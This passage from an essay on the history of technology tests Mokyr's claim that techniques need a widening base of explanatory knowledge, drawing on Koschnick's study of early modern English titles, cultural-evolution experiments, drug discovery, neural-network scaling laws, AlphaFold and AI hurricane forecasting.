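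Koschnick started with 285,985 titles published in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, and added short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. English title pages of the period averaged about 55 words and read like abstracts. Most of the books have nothing to do with nature or technique. Koschnick classed 6,266 titles as propositional (applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias) and 4,784 as prescriptive (patents and works on trades, agriculture, navigation and scientific instruments). The main results use only 2,940 propositional and 3,119 prescriptive titles.

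Koschnick compared titles using a language model that converts each one into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for titles that have similar meanings. The model was trained on historical texts. A model trained only on modern English might not associate "fire engine" with steam engines, or phlogiston with what was then respectable science.

Two ratios then do the work:

- **Innovativeness** is a title's similarity to works published in its field over the next twenty years, divided by its similarity to earlier works in the field. A title scores above 1 if its field later came to look more like it.
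- **Spillover** is a title's similarity to recent works of the other kind, divided by the similarity that its closest predecessors in its own field had to those works. A title scores above 1 if it borrowed more than its predecessors did.

For example, if a telescope patent scores 0.66 for similarity to later patents and 0.60 for similarity to earlier ones, its innovativeness is 0.66 ÷ 0.60 = 1.1. If it scores 0.50 for similarity to recent works of science, and its closest predecessors scored 0.40, its spillover is 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25. Koschnick asked whether titles with more spillover tended to be more innovative, after allowing for their field, year and length.

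The relationship is expressed as an exponent. In the period 1760–1779 the exponent for techniques was 0.146, so a doubling of spillover went with innovativeness multiplied by 2<sup>0.146</sup>, or about 1.106. The table converts all the exponents in this way:

| Period | Change in innovativeness of techniques when spillover from propositional knowledge doubles | Change in innovativeness of propositional works when spillover from techniques doubles |
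|---|---|---|
| 1660–1679 | −10.1% | −1.0% |
| 1680–1699 | −11.2% | +1.0% |
| 1700–1719 | −8.1% | −1.3% |
| 1720–1739 | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| 1740–1759 | +8.8% | +9.5% |
| 1760–1779 | +10.6% | +8.3% |

The figures for techniques between 1680 and 1719, and all four figures after 1740, are unlikely to be due to chance. The others could be zero. Borrowing from learned works was therefore associated with less innovation in techniques at first, then with no clear difference, and finally with more. Borrowing from techniques made no clear difference to propositional works until 1740. This timing fits Mokyr's account well.

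The effect is modest, however, because a doubling of spillover is a very large change. Spillover from propositional knowledge was only 8.7 percent higher for Fellows of the Royal Society than for other writers on technique. At the rate for 1760–1779, a difference of that size goes with about 1.2 percent more innovativeness.

#### Where the early harm and the later gains came from

Mokyr's examples of harmful feedback involve people who trusted a false theory. Koschnick's negative figures seem to have a more mundane cause. They come from astronomy, which then included almanacs and astrology, and from mathematics and encyclopedias. Borrowing from physics or chemistry was never associated with significantly less innovation. The titles that lower the early figures include *The Queens Closet Opened*, a collection of household recipes and remedies, and guides to caring for horses, all of which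 repeated old learning. They also include a 1718 description of Villette's great burning glass, which could melt metal but needed strong sunshine.

By 1760–1779 the gains for techniques came mainly from applied physics and astronomy. Doubling the spillover from physics alone was associated with 10.8 percent more innovativeness, compared with 2.1 percent for chemistry. The scales for different subjects may not be strictly comparable, but the weak result for chemistry is consistent with Cullen's unkept promises.

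The ten titles that contribute most to the later gains include John Dollond's 1758 patent for a telescope lens that combined different kinds of glass, Henry Baker's *The Microscope Made Easy*, Michael Combrune's essay on the principles of brewing and Francis Home's *The Principles of Agriculture and Vegetation* (1756). Home's book belongs to the farming literature whose practical value Mokyr doubts. Koschnick's ratio measures whether later books resembled Home's, and a book can influence later books without improving anyone's harvest. The list also contains a commentary on coins, weights and measures, which the classification had put under navigation.

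Patents are closer to workshop practice than books are. Among 784 patents, Koschnick found no relationship between spillover from propositional knowledge and innovativeness before 1760. In 1760–1779, a doubling of this spillover was associated with 9.4 percent more innovativeness. The relationship was strongest for engines, food, glass, metals, mining, pottery and ships.

Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles. This is a serious gap, because cotton spinning was the most famous industry of the Industrial Revolution. Koschnick suggests that textile inventors relied on tinkering, or that textiles had few links to other fields of invention. Mokyr accepts that textile problems were simpler than those in chemistry or power engineering, but adds that mechanical science reached the mills soon enough to matter. Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr had earlier noticed that textile inventors differed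 from others. They warn in the abstract of their working paper, reprinted in Anti-Dismal's *Human capital and the industrial revolution* (2011), that conclusions drawn from textiles are likely to mislead about the whole economy. The warning is reasonable, but evidence that knowledge mattered in pottery and engines doesn't show that it mattered in cotton either.

#### How reliable are the measures?

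Koschnick's measures are noisy. Across patents from 1720 to 1799, the raw correlation between a patent's innovativeness ratio and the number of later references to it is 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This accounts for 0.04 percent of the variation. The correlation between a book's innovativeness and its number of editions is 0.07. To check the spillover ratio, Koschnick tested whether authors who published in both kinds of knowledge scored higher on it, and the correlation is 0.04.

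These low correlations are a less serious problem than they seem. Even in modern data, the correlation between a patent's citations and its market value is only 0.11. After Koschnick controlled for the year of publication, the link between innovativeness and later references became statistically clear. Random error in a measure also tends to hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. But with correlations this low, the score of any single title is not very reliable.

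A shared error in the two ratios would be more worrying. If fashionable authors adopted a learned style after 1740, and later authors copied them, both ratios would rise even if no one had learned anything useful. Koschnick therefore ran the same analysis on placebos, fields that should not have helped techniques or science. Borrowing from poetry, drama, prophecies, biographies and similar works was never associated with comparable gains, and neither was borrowing from academic subjects such as logic and philosophy.

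Koschnick then tried every other subject in the catalogue as a placebo. For 1760–1779, none produced an effect as large as the one between propositional and prescriptive knowledge, in either direction. If these two kinds of knowledge were no different from the other subjects, they would produce the largest effect about one time in 45. For 1740–1759, one placebo did produce a larger effect, as medical works appeared to make propositional works more innovative. This does little to weaken the result, since Mokyr would count medicine as propositional knowledge. Koschnick had left it out to concentrate on the physical sciences.

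The result held up in most other checks. The gains after 1740 remained when Koschnick had a language model rewrite all the titles in plainer English. When he shuffled the publication dates at random within each field, the effect disappeared, as it should. But the gain for propositional works in 1760–1779 is no longer statistically clear when patents are included in the measure of how much scientists borrowed from techniques. Koschnick leaves patents out on the ground that few people could consult them.

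Koschnick also tested Ó Gráda's idea about measurement. For techniques between 1740 and 1779, spillover was associated with larger gains in innovativeness in titles whose language was close to that of precise measurement. A doubling of spillover was associated with about 7 percent more innovativeness in a typical title, and nearly 10 percent more in a title whose language was much closer to that of precise measurement than average. Perhaps propositional knowledge helped most when people could measure what they were doing, as Smeaton did with his model waterwheel.

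Koschnick stresses that all these results are associations and do not show that borrowing made any particular title innovative. Talented authors may have read more widely. A clever engineer who read the *Philosophical Transactions* might have been just as inventive without it. None of the placebo tests can rule this out, because such an engineer would have had less reason to borrow from poetry.

The dates also limit what the test can show about Mokyr's main question. Koschnick needs twenty years of later titles to score each title, so the results stop in 1779, before Watt's engines were turning factory machinery. The study is good evidence that something like the feedback loop had begun by then, but it cannot show that the loop kept invention going in the nineteenth century, when Mokyr thinks earlier societies would have stalled.

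### Has anyone compared wide bases with narrow ones?

A direct test of Mokyr's claim would compare well-understood techniques with poorly understood ones to see which kept improving. None of these studies does this. Khan compares inventors by their education, but a highly trained inventor can still work on a technique that nobody understands. The French and English studies compare places, each of which used hundreds of techniques with epistemic bases ranging from narrow to wide. Koschnick gives each title a single score for the year it appeared, so the data do not follow any technique over time.

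Koschnick's doctoral thesis comes closest to testing Mokyr's claim. It examined English patents from 1700 to 1820 and found that those worded most like scientific writing were more innovative than the rest. This at least compares individual inventions, but a patent can resemble a scientific book because its author liked learned words, and an invention described without any science may rest on a great deal of workshop knowledge. The comparison also concerns how new and influential an invention was when it appeared, while Mokyr's claim is about the decades afterwards.

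To run the missing test, a historian could start with techniques in use around 1800 and record what people could explain about each. Measuring how each technique performed over the next fifty years would be harder, in units such as coal burned per horsepower or hours of labour per pound of yarn. The sample would have to include cotton spinning, the industry where Koschnick found no sign that borrowed knowledge helped, because its machines kept improving long after 1779.

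## Can techniques keep improving without understanding?

Many anthropologists think that tools and methods can improve for centuries even when nobody who uses them knows why they work. People copy whoever seems most successful, small errors and experiments introduce variations, and the better versions spread. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson defend this view, which they call the cultural niche hypothesis. The rival cognitive niche hypothesis explains human success by each person's ability to reason about cause and effect. If Henrich and his colleagues are right, a narrow epistemic base may hold a technique back much less than Mokyr supposes.

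### What copying can achieve

In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe the bows of the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic. These hunters had no good bow wood, only driftwood, horn and antler, which resist squeezing better than stretching. Drawing a bow stretches the side facing away from the archer. Inuit bow makers lashed a web of sinew, which resists stretching, to that side. Makers elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the glues available to the Inuit probably would not have held in the cold and damp.

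A clever newcomer could not have worked all this out in time to survive. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's British expedition near King William Island, where Inuit had lived for centuries. His men had a large library, food for three years and about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He asked the Inuit to teach him and brought his crew through safely.

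Even people who grew up with a technique may be unable to reinvent it. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them, and went without until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced both in about 1862.

These stories show that intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge, but they do not show that the inherited knowledge lacked explanations. Inuit bow makers may have known that sinew kept a bow from snapping.

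Henrich's example of bitter manioc, which *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* retells, is better evidence. The root contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who stopped once the bitterness had gone, thinking the root was safe, would save a lot of work but slowly poison the family. People who follow the whole recipe without asking why avoid this harm.

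### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested in a laboratory whether a device could improve while its makers' understanding did not. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gave 12<sup>4</sup>, or 20,736, possible arrangements. The wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle, which makes it easier to spin up, and if they are unevenly placed in the right way, which gives it a better start.

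There were 14 chains of five students. Each student had five trials and then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain. After the trials, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, and the best possible wheel would have reached about 154. Understanding did not improve. The first students scored 4.60 out of 10 on the test and the fifth scored 4.47, not far above the 3.3 expected from guessing among three answers.

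In another 14 chains, the students also wrote down a theory for their successors. Their wheels got faster at about the same rate as those in the other chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, while 15 got one about the distance of the weights from the axle, 17 got one about their uneven placing, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students whose theory covered only one factor tried a narrower range of wheels, and they learned more about that factor and less about the other.

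François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues suspected that the test was flawed. As *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains, students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was always wrong. A student who assumed that the three answers were about equally common would lose marks for a reason unrelated to understanding. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed. They got a similar result in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, where participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

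A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and reported the results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They gave the test and also graded the written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Test scores were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. The team concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of them.

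The original claim that understanding stayed flat therefore looks doubtful. But the replications don't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits a fast wheel with its weights near the axle can infer half of the theory from it, so the improvement may have produced the understanding. Mokyr would recognise this as a technique enlarging propositional knowledge. Experimenters could test whether understanding speeds up improvement by giving only some chains the full correct theory and seeing which chains improve sooner.

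Heyes argues in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that Osiurak's side, which attributes improvement to "technical reasoning", does not settle whether this is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning about tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, such experiments show little more than that people in Western countries today think when they handle tools. Heyes also criticizes Henrich's side for not saying what goes on in people's minds when they copy.

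### Hadza bow makers

ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports on a study by Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood of the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania and depend on their bows for a living. Over 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys begin making their own as young as three. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked, for instance, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat farther from the wood.

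The team compared the answers with engineering research and found that the bow makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow's design but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and nobody knew much more than the rest. Some design choices seemed to be based on custom rather than performance.

Apparently no Hadza understand bows thoroughly. This matters for Mokyr's thesis because he measures a society's base by what its best-informed members know, so he could otherwise have replied that most Hadza rely on a few experts. But the study shows only that hunters can make excellent bows with a partial understanding, which Mokyr never denied. It records what bow makers knew at one time, not whether their bows were improving. Makers who follow custom may have stopped looking for improvements long ago, as Mokyr would expect.

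### Where copying runs out

The wheel experiment cannot show endless improvement either, because one of its 20,736 arrangements is the best. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, makes this limit central to his theory. He distinguishes optimising a tool that uses a fixed set of natural effects from bringing in a new effect. Optimising a wooden spear means sharpening it until the point becomes too fragile. More skill cannot overcome that limit, but hardening the point in a fire does, because heat changes the wood.

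The bicycle followed the same pattern. The earliest riders pushed along the ground with their feet. Makers then put pedals on the front wheel and enlarged that wheel to get more distance from each turn, until bicycles became dangerously unstable. The chain drive removed the need for a large wheel, since a small one could now turn several times for each turn of the pedals.

Derex thinks optimisation needs very little understanding, and one of his examples is the violin. Over several centuries, makers changed the sound holes of its ancestors from simple circles to the *f* shape, which roughly doubled how efficiently air moving through the holes produced sound. Over the next two centuries, workshops such as those of Amati and Stradivari lengthened the holes by about 30 percent, which gave about 60 percent more power. The changes were small enough to have come from slips in copying, provided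 makers kept using the louder instruments as models. We can't rule out that some makers experimented on purpose.

This brings Derex, a leading experimenter on blind improvement, close to Mokyr. Both hold that tinkering within a fixed set of possibilities slows and then stops. Derex's new effects play the same part as the new basic ideas in Basnet and Magee's simulation. Derex and Mokyr differ over how people get beyond the limit. Derex allows that accident can reveal a new effect, as when an animal playing with stones cracks a nut. But many effects bring no reward on their own. The springiness of wood is useless to a hunter until someone combines it with a string and an arrow, so Derex thinks combining effects probably requires people to imagine a purpose and reason about causes. In *Cumulative Culture* (2026), an encyclopedia article, he still calls it an open question whether cultural progress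 depends on such reasoning or merely benefits from it.

Copied instructions can also fail before they reach any limit if circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues this, and the navy's switch from lemons to limes showed it. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes an experiment in which players of a fishing game left messages for their successors. When the game stayed the same, most messages only named a bait, and results improved over six generations. When the game changed between generations, more players wrote about which fish to aim for, but many still recommended baits that no longer worked, and results did not improve.

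### Propellers without a full theory

Engineers can search far more methodically than violin makers did. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, gives the best-known example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested model propellers for the American government's aeronautics committee. An existing theory treated each slice of a propeller blade as a small wing, but its predictions were too inaccurate for designers to rely on.

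Durand and Lesley began with 48 models, each three feet across. The models combined different values of features such as blade width, cross-section and pitch (how steeply the blades cut into the air). The two men ran each model in a wind tunnel at a range of speeds and measured its thrust and the power it absorbed. Unlike the potter who changed one setting at a time, they tested combinations, so they could catch changes that work only together.

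They applied the results to real aeroplanes using the ratio *V*/(*nD*), where *V* is the speed of the air, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the propeller's diameter. A three-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 45 feet a second has a ratio of 45/(30 × 3), or 0.5. So does a nine-foot propeller of the same shape turning 20 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 90 feet a second. The two should have nearly the same efficiency, so a designer could look up a full-size propeller's efficiency on a chart made from model tests. Later flight tests differed from the charts by several percent, which was close enough to be useful.

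Vincenti calls this method parameter variation and traces it to Smeaton's experiments with waterwheels. He argues that it lets engineers design when the theory they need does not exist.

By Mokyr's broad definition, such charts are themselves a wider epistemic base, so the propeller tests are not a counterexample to his thesis. The charts partly pass a stricter test, which is whether the knowledge extends beyond what people have already tried. A designer could use them to predict the efficiency of a propeller whose pitch lay between those of two models, or of one three times the models' size. But the designer could not use them to predict that drag would rise sharply and efficiency would fall as the blade tips approached the speed of sound. An explanation of how air behaves at those speeds would have made that prediction possible.

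Durand and Lesley had a good theory of how to test propellers, even though they lacked a theory of the propeller itself. The ratio that let them apply results from models to aeroplanes came from physical reasoning about which quantities matter. Without that ratio, they would have had to test full-size propellers.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Surgeons have used ether since 1846, and researchers still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Lithium has calmed patients with mania since 1949, when the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported his first cases. Cade was following a mistaken theory about uric acid and chose lithium because it helped the acid dissolve. He then noticed that guinea pigs became placid after he injected them with lithium.

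Anaesthetics also kept improving, which makes them a harder case for Mokyr than a drug that merely works. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more easily a substance dissolves in oil, the smaller the dose needed to anaesthetise an animal. This rule gave chemists a property to look for but didn't explain how anaesthetics act. In 1951 the British chemist Charles Suckling made halothane, which anaesthetists welcomed because, unlike ether, it does not catch fire. Suckling could aim for a non-flammable anaesthetic because he knew how fluorine makes a molecule more stable. As with aspirin, chemists' knowledge of molecules had grown faster than their knowledge of the body.

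Since about 1990, most drug companies have tried to start from an understanding of the disease instead. In target-based discovery, researchers first identify a molecule in the body that seems to cause a disease and then look for a compound that acts on it. In phenotypic discovery, they test compounds on cells or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, even without knowing why. If understanding makes invention easier, the target-based method should do better.

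In *How were new medicines discovered?*, David Swinney and Jason Anthony (2011) traced the origins of drugs that American regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. Of the 50 small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way, 28 came from phenotypic screening and only 17 from the target-based method. Among drugs that followed an earlier one with the same mechanism, the target-based method led by 83 to 30. Researchers seem to tend to find new mechanisms by trial and error, then use their understanding of those mechanisms to refine them.

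Jörg Eder and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about new mechanisms in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014). They extended the period to 2013 and credited target-based methods with 78 of 113 new kinds of drug. Of those 78, 33 were biologics such as antibodies. Only eight drugs met their narrower definition of phenotypic screening, while another 25 came from chemists who had started with compounds whose effects were already known.

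The disagreement is therefore partly about labels and partly due to the years that target-based projects needed to reach the market. Neither count can show which method is more efficient, because both leave out the failures. A method that produced twice as many drugs as the other but took four times the spending would be less efficient.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has become less efficient when the cost of failures is included. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the rule that computer chips keep getting better and cheaper.

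Biology and chemistry advanced greatly over the same period. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year grew about 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the first methods of the 1970s. If a wider epistemic base makes invention easier, drugs should have become cheaper to find.

Scannell and his colleagues offer several explanations that don't depend on how much scientists knew. Regulators became more cautious after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. A new drug also has to improve on the old ones, which stay on the market as cheap generics. The team call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since new songs would sell badly if every Beatles record were free and listeners never tired of them. Companies had also spent too freely.

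Their remaining explanation, that companies overrated what basic biology and mass screening could do, counts more directly against a simple version of Mokyr's thesis. A laboratory can test a million compounds against a protein, but if blocking that protein does not help patients, the search only finds ineffective compounds faster. Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016) later calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the results in patients by 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect, could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

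Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then rose a little. They credited this partly to better information about the causes of disease. A shift towards rare diseases, for which companies can run smaller trials, probably also helped.

Genetics provides stronger evidence that the right kind of knowledge improves drug development. Some people carry genetic variants that make a protein more or less active, so researchers can see whether those people get a disease more or less often. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get through clinical trials if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease.

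In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr replied to Eroom's law that science builds "taller and taller ladders" to the harder inventions. His claim is compatible with Eroom's law, which is about the cost of developing new drugs rather than whether people can develop them. Edward Stone could not have made the COX-2 painkillers at any price, and each new drug may still cost more than the last.

A defender of Mokyr could even argue that the relevant epistemic base never widened much, because companies learned a great deal about proteins but much less about why people fall ill. This argument would be circular if failed research were the only sign of a narrow base, but researchers can check whether genetic evidence links a drug target to a disease without looking at how the drug performed.

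### Deep learning

Deep learning is a recent technique that improved fast with little theory behind it. Programmers build an artificial neural network, which contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on examples. After each batch, a program nudges the numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a 2012 contest to label photographs, the winning network failed to include the right label among its five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner's error rate had fallen to 3.6 percent.

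Many of the improvements to neural networks came from changes that worked for reasons nobody could establish. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals passing between a network's layers so that it trains faster. They thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs steady. Three years later Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made those inputs unsteady again, and the networks still trained well. By then engineers were already using the method widely. In 2020 Noam Shazeer proposed several successful changes to language models, offered no explanation for them and credited "divine benevolence".

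Researchers did not search entirely at random, though. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which predict how a model's loss, or error in predicting the next piece of a text it has not seen, falls as the model gets larger and trains for longer on more text. When the size of the model and the amount of text were well chosen, loss fell roughly in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it would have taken about a million times the computation. The returns were small but predictable, so a company could use small models to estimate whether an expensive large one would be worth training.

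These laws resemble Durand and Lesley's charts, and they had the same weakness. Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the computation to make their model about 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used about the same amount of computation. Kaplan's team erred partly because they had not matched the learning rate schedule, which controls how the nudges shrink over time, to the length of each training run. Nobody had a theory that could have predicted how much this would matter, and the field built oversized models for about two years.

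Deep learning counts against the claim that a poorly understood technique soon stalls. But improvement may still need propositional knowledge, which developers had in the form of scaling laws. These laws are regularities in how networks behave, and they apply to models that nobody has trained yet. Developers could therefore predict a good deal about how a model would behave while understanding very little of the cause.

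### When blind improvement works

Deep learning suited trial and error unusually well. Researchers could train a small network in hours and judge each change by a single number. Making networks larger also worked across many designs, so researchers did not have to get everything else right first. Students in the wheel experiment had similar advantages. A chain of five students made only 25 trials among more than 20,000 possible arrangements, but they could still improve because each trial took under a minute and moving a weight slightly usually changed the speed only slightly.

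Improving a technique without understanding it is much slower when its parts affect one another. *The cultural evolution of technology* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) follows the ship's rudder through more than five hundred years. Medieval Mediterranean ships steered with oars on their sides, one of which was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. In the fourteenth century, Mediterranean shipwrights adopted a Baltic design that hung a single rudder from the stern on iron hinges. At first it made large ships hard to handle, because the rudder sat in the churning water behind a rounded hull. Over the next few centuries, builders added masts, straightened the sternpost and narrowed the stern, and the new rudder then worked well. Someone who understood how water flows around a hull could have changed the stern and the rudder together.

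Manioc shows that people can sometimes improve a technique without understanding it, even when its results are slow and invisible. If healthier families attract more imitators, a safe recipe can spread even if no cook knows what each step does. But this takes many lifetimes, and people get ill in the meantime.

Drug companies face all the difficulties at once. A large clinical trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years, its result may be visible only in the statistics, and a change that helps one organ can harm another, as happened with the COX-2 drugs. Even when better knowledge suggests no new drugs, it can make trial and error practical again by providing a cheap test that predicts what will happen in patients. Guinea pigs gave researchers such a test for scurvy, because they get the disease for the same reason people do. Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease,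 so researchers breed mice with an imitation of it, which they can cure without learning whether the drug will help a patient.

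## Does a model that predicts but cannot be explained count as understanding?

People can use a trained neural network to predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried, which is much of what they want from an explanation. But they usually can't tell which features of nature the predictions depend on, so they have trouble judging when the network will fail or how else they might use the regularities it has learned. Whether such a network widens a technique's epistemic base depends on how far it can replace an explanation.

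For Mokyr, a society's knowledge includes whatever people have stored and can still retrieve. Training a neural network stores regularities in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People with a copy of the network can use these regularities to make predictions, although nobody knows them in the way an engineer knows Carnot's limit on the efficiency of steam engines.

The program in such a system is a technique, and each correct prediction is a piece of propositional knowledge, like an entry in a table of melting points. The regularities in the weights are harder to classify. Their access cost is low for getting one prediction but very high for extracting the general rule. If an epistemic base includes only knowledge that extends beyond cases already tried, a network qualifies to the extent that its predictions hold up on new cases, which researchers can test.

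### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered its AlphaFold 2 system in a contest to predict structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median error in placing the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

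DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been filling since 1971. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. Biologists already knew this, and DeepMind designed the network to use it. But nobody has turned the trained network's weights into a theory of folding, and AlphaFold predicts only the protein's final shape, not how the chain reaches it.

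DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures. In 2024 Victoria Deneke and colleagues used AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that a little-studied protein, TMEM81, joins two others on the sperm's surface. The team then showed that male fish and mice without TMEM81 were infertile. The same year DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs.

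### Hurricanes

Forecasters could explain much about hurricanes before they had AI. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes their "dynamical" models, which use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the movement of air and heat. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model does not use these equations. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

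The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model also predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts by experts at the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It only matched the official forecasts of storms' strength. HCCA, a program that blends several models and corrects their biases as it goes, predicted strength best.

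The comparison is slightly unfair to the human forecasters, who deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. A forecast that changes direction every six hours is hard to use for people deciding whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model predicted its path with the smallest overall error, but its predictions kept shifting. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

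### Which jobs can prediction do alone?

A wide epistemic base helps people avoid dead ends, tune a technique, move it to new conditions and combine it with others. Unexplained predictions are most useful for avoiding dead ends. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and used AlphaFold or a similar network to discard unpromising designs before making any. They found that this raised the success rate nearly tenfold. However, AlphaFold can reject only one design at a time, whereas nineteenth-century chemists knew enough to give up on alchemy without testing each recipe for gold.

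Prediction can also help with tuning if people can try many settings on the model. Martin Pacesa and colleagues (2025) did this with BindCraft, a program that repeatedly adjusts a protein's sequence until AlphaFold predicts that it will bind to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 percent of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. Yet AlphaFold is poor at predicting the effects of small changes to an existing protein. Marina Pak and colleagues (2023) found that its output was at best very weakly related to how much a single mutation weakened a protein. This may be partly because AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which contains few proteins that fail to fold.

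Developers can also improve a model's forecasts without understanding the model. In 2025 the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was good at predicting storms' paths, but so bad at predicting their strength that simple historical averages did better. In August 2026 the centre added a correction to the model's output. On the 2025 storms it cut the error by two-thirds, and the developers did not have to find out why the network made storms too weak. WPLG Local 10 cautions that the correction so far applies only to single forecasts, and that forecasters rely more on sets of many forecasts.

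#### New conditions

Unexplained predictions are least reliable when conditions change. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two shapes. It predicted both shapes for about a third of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with ones that could not. The models still put the ATP in the same spot, though someone who knew why it binds there would have expected it to come loose.

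AlphaFold has done more than memorise its examples, though. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate protein shapes without any information about related proteins, and it was still good at telling accurate shapes from inaccurate ones. They concluded that the network had learned an approximate version of the physics that makes some shapes more stable than others.

Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 miles an hour, was a demanding test for DeepMind's weather model. Michigan Public (2025) reported that forecast models gave different paths for the storm a week before it struck, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted both its path and its Category 5 strength. Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic storms on record, but the model's training data included comparable storms from the Pacific.

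Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples matter. They retrained another AI weather model, FourCastNet, after removing every storm of Category 3 or above from its data, and it badly underestimated Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model forecast strong storms there better than when they had removed them everywhere, apparently because it could draw on examples from other oceans. An AI model may therefore fail on a storm unlike any in the world's records, even if it can cope with one that is new only to a particular region. A model that solves the equations of physics also makes errors, but it does not need examples of similar storms.

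#### New combinations

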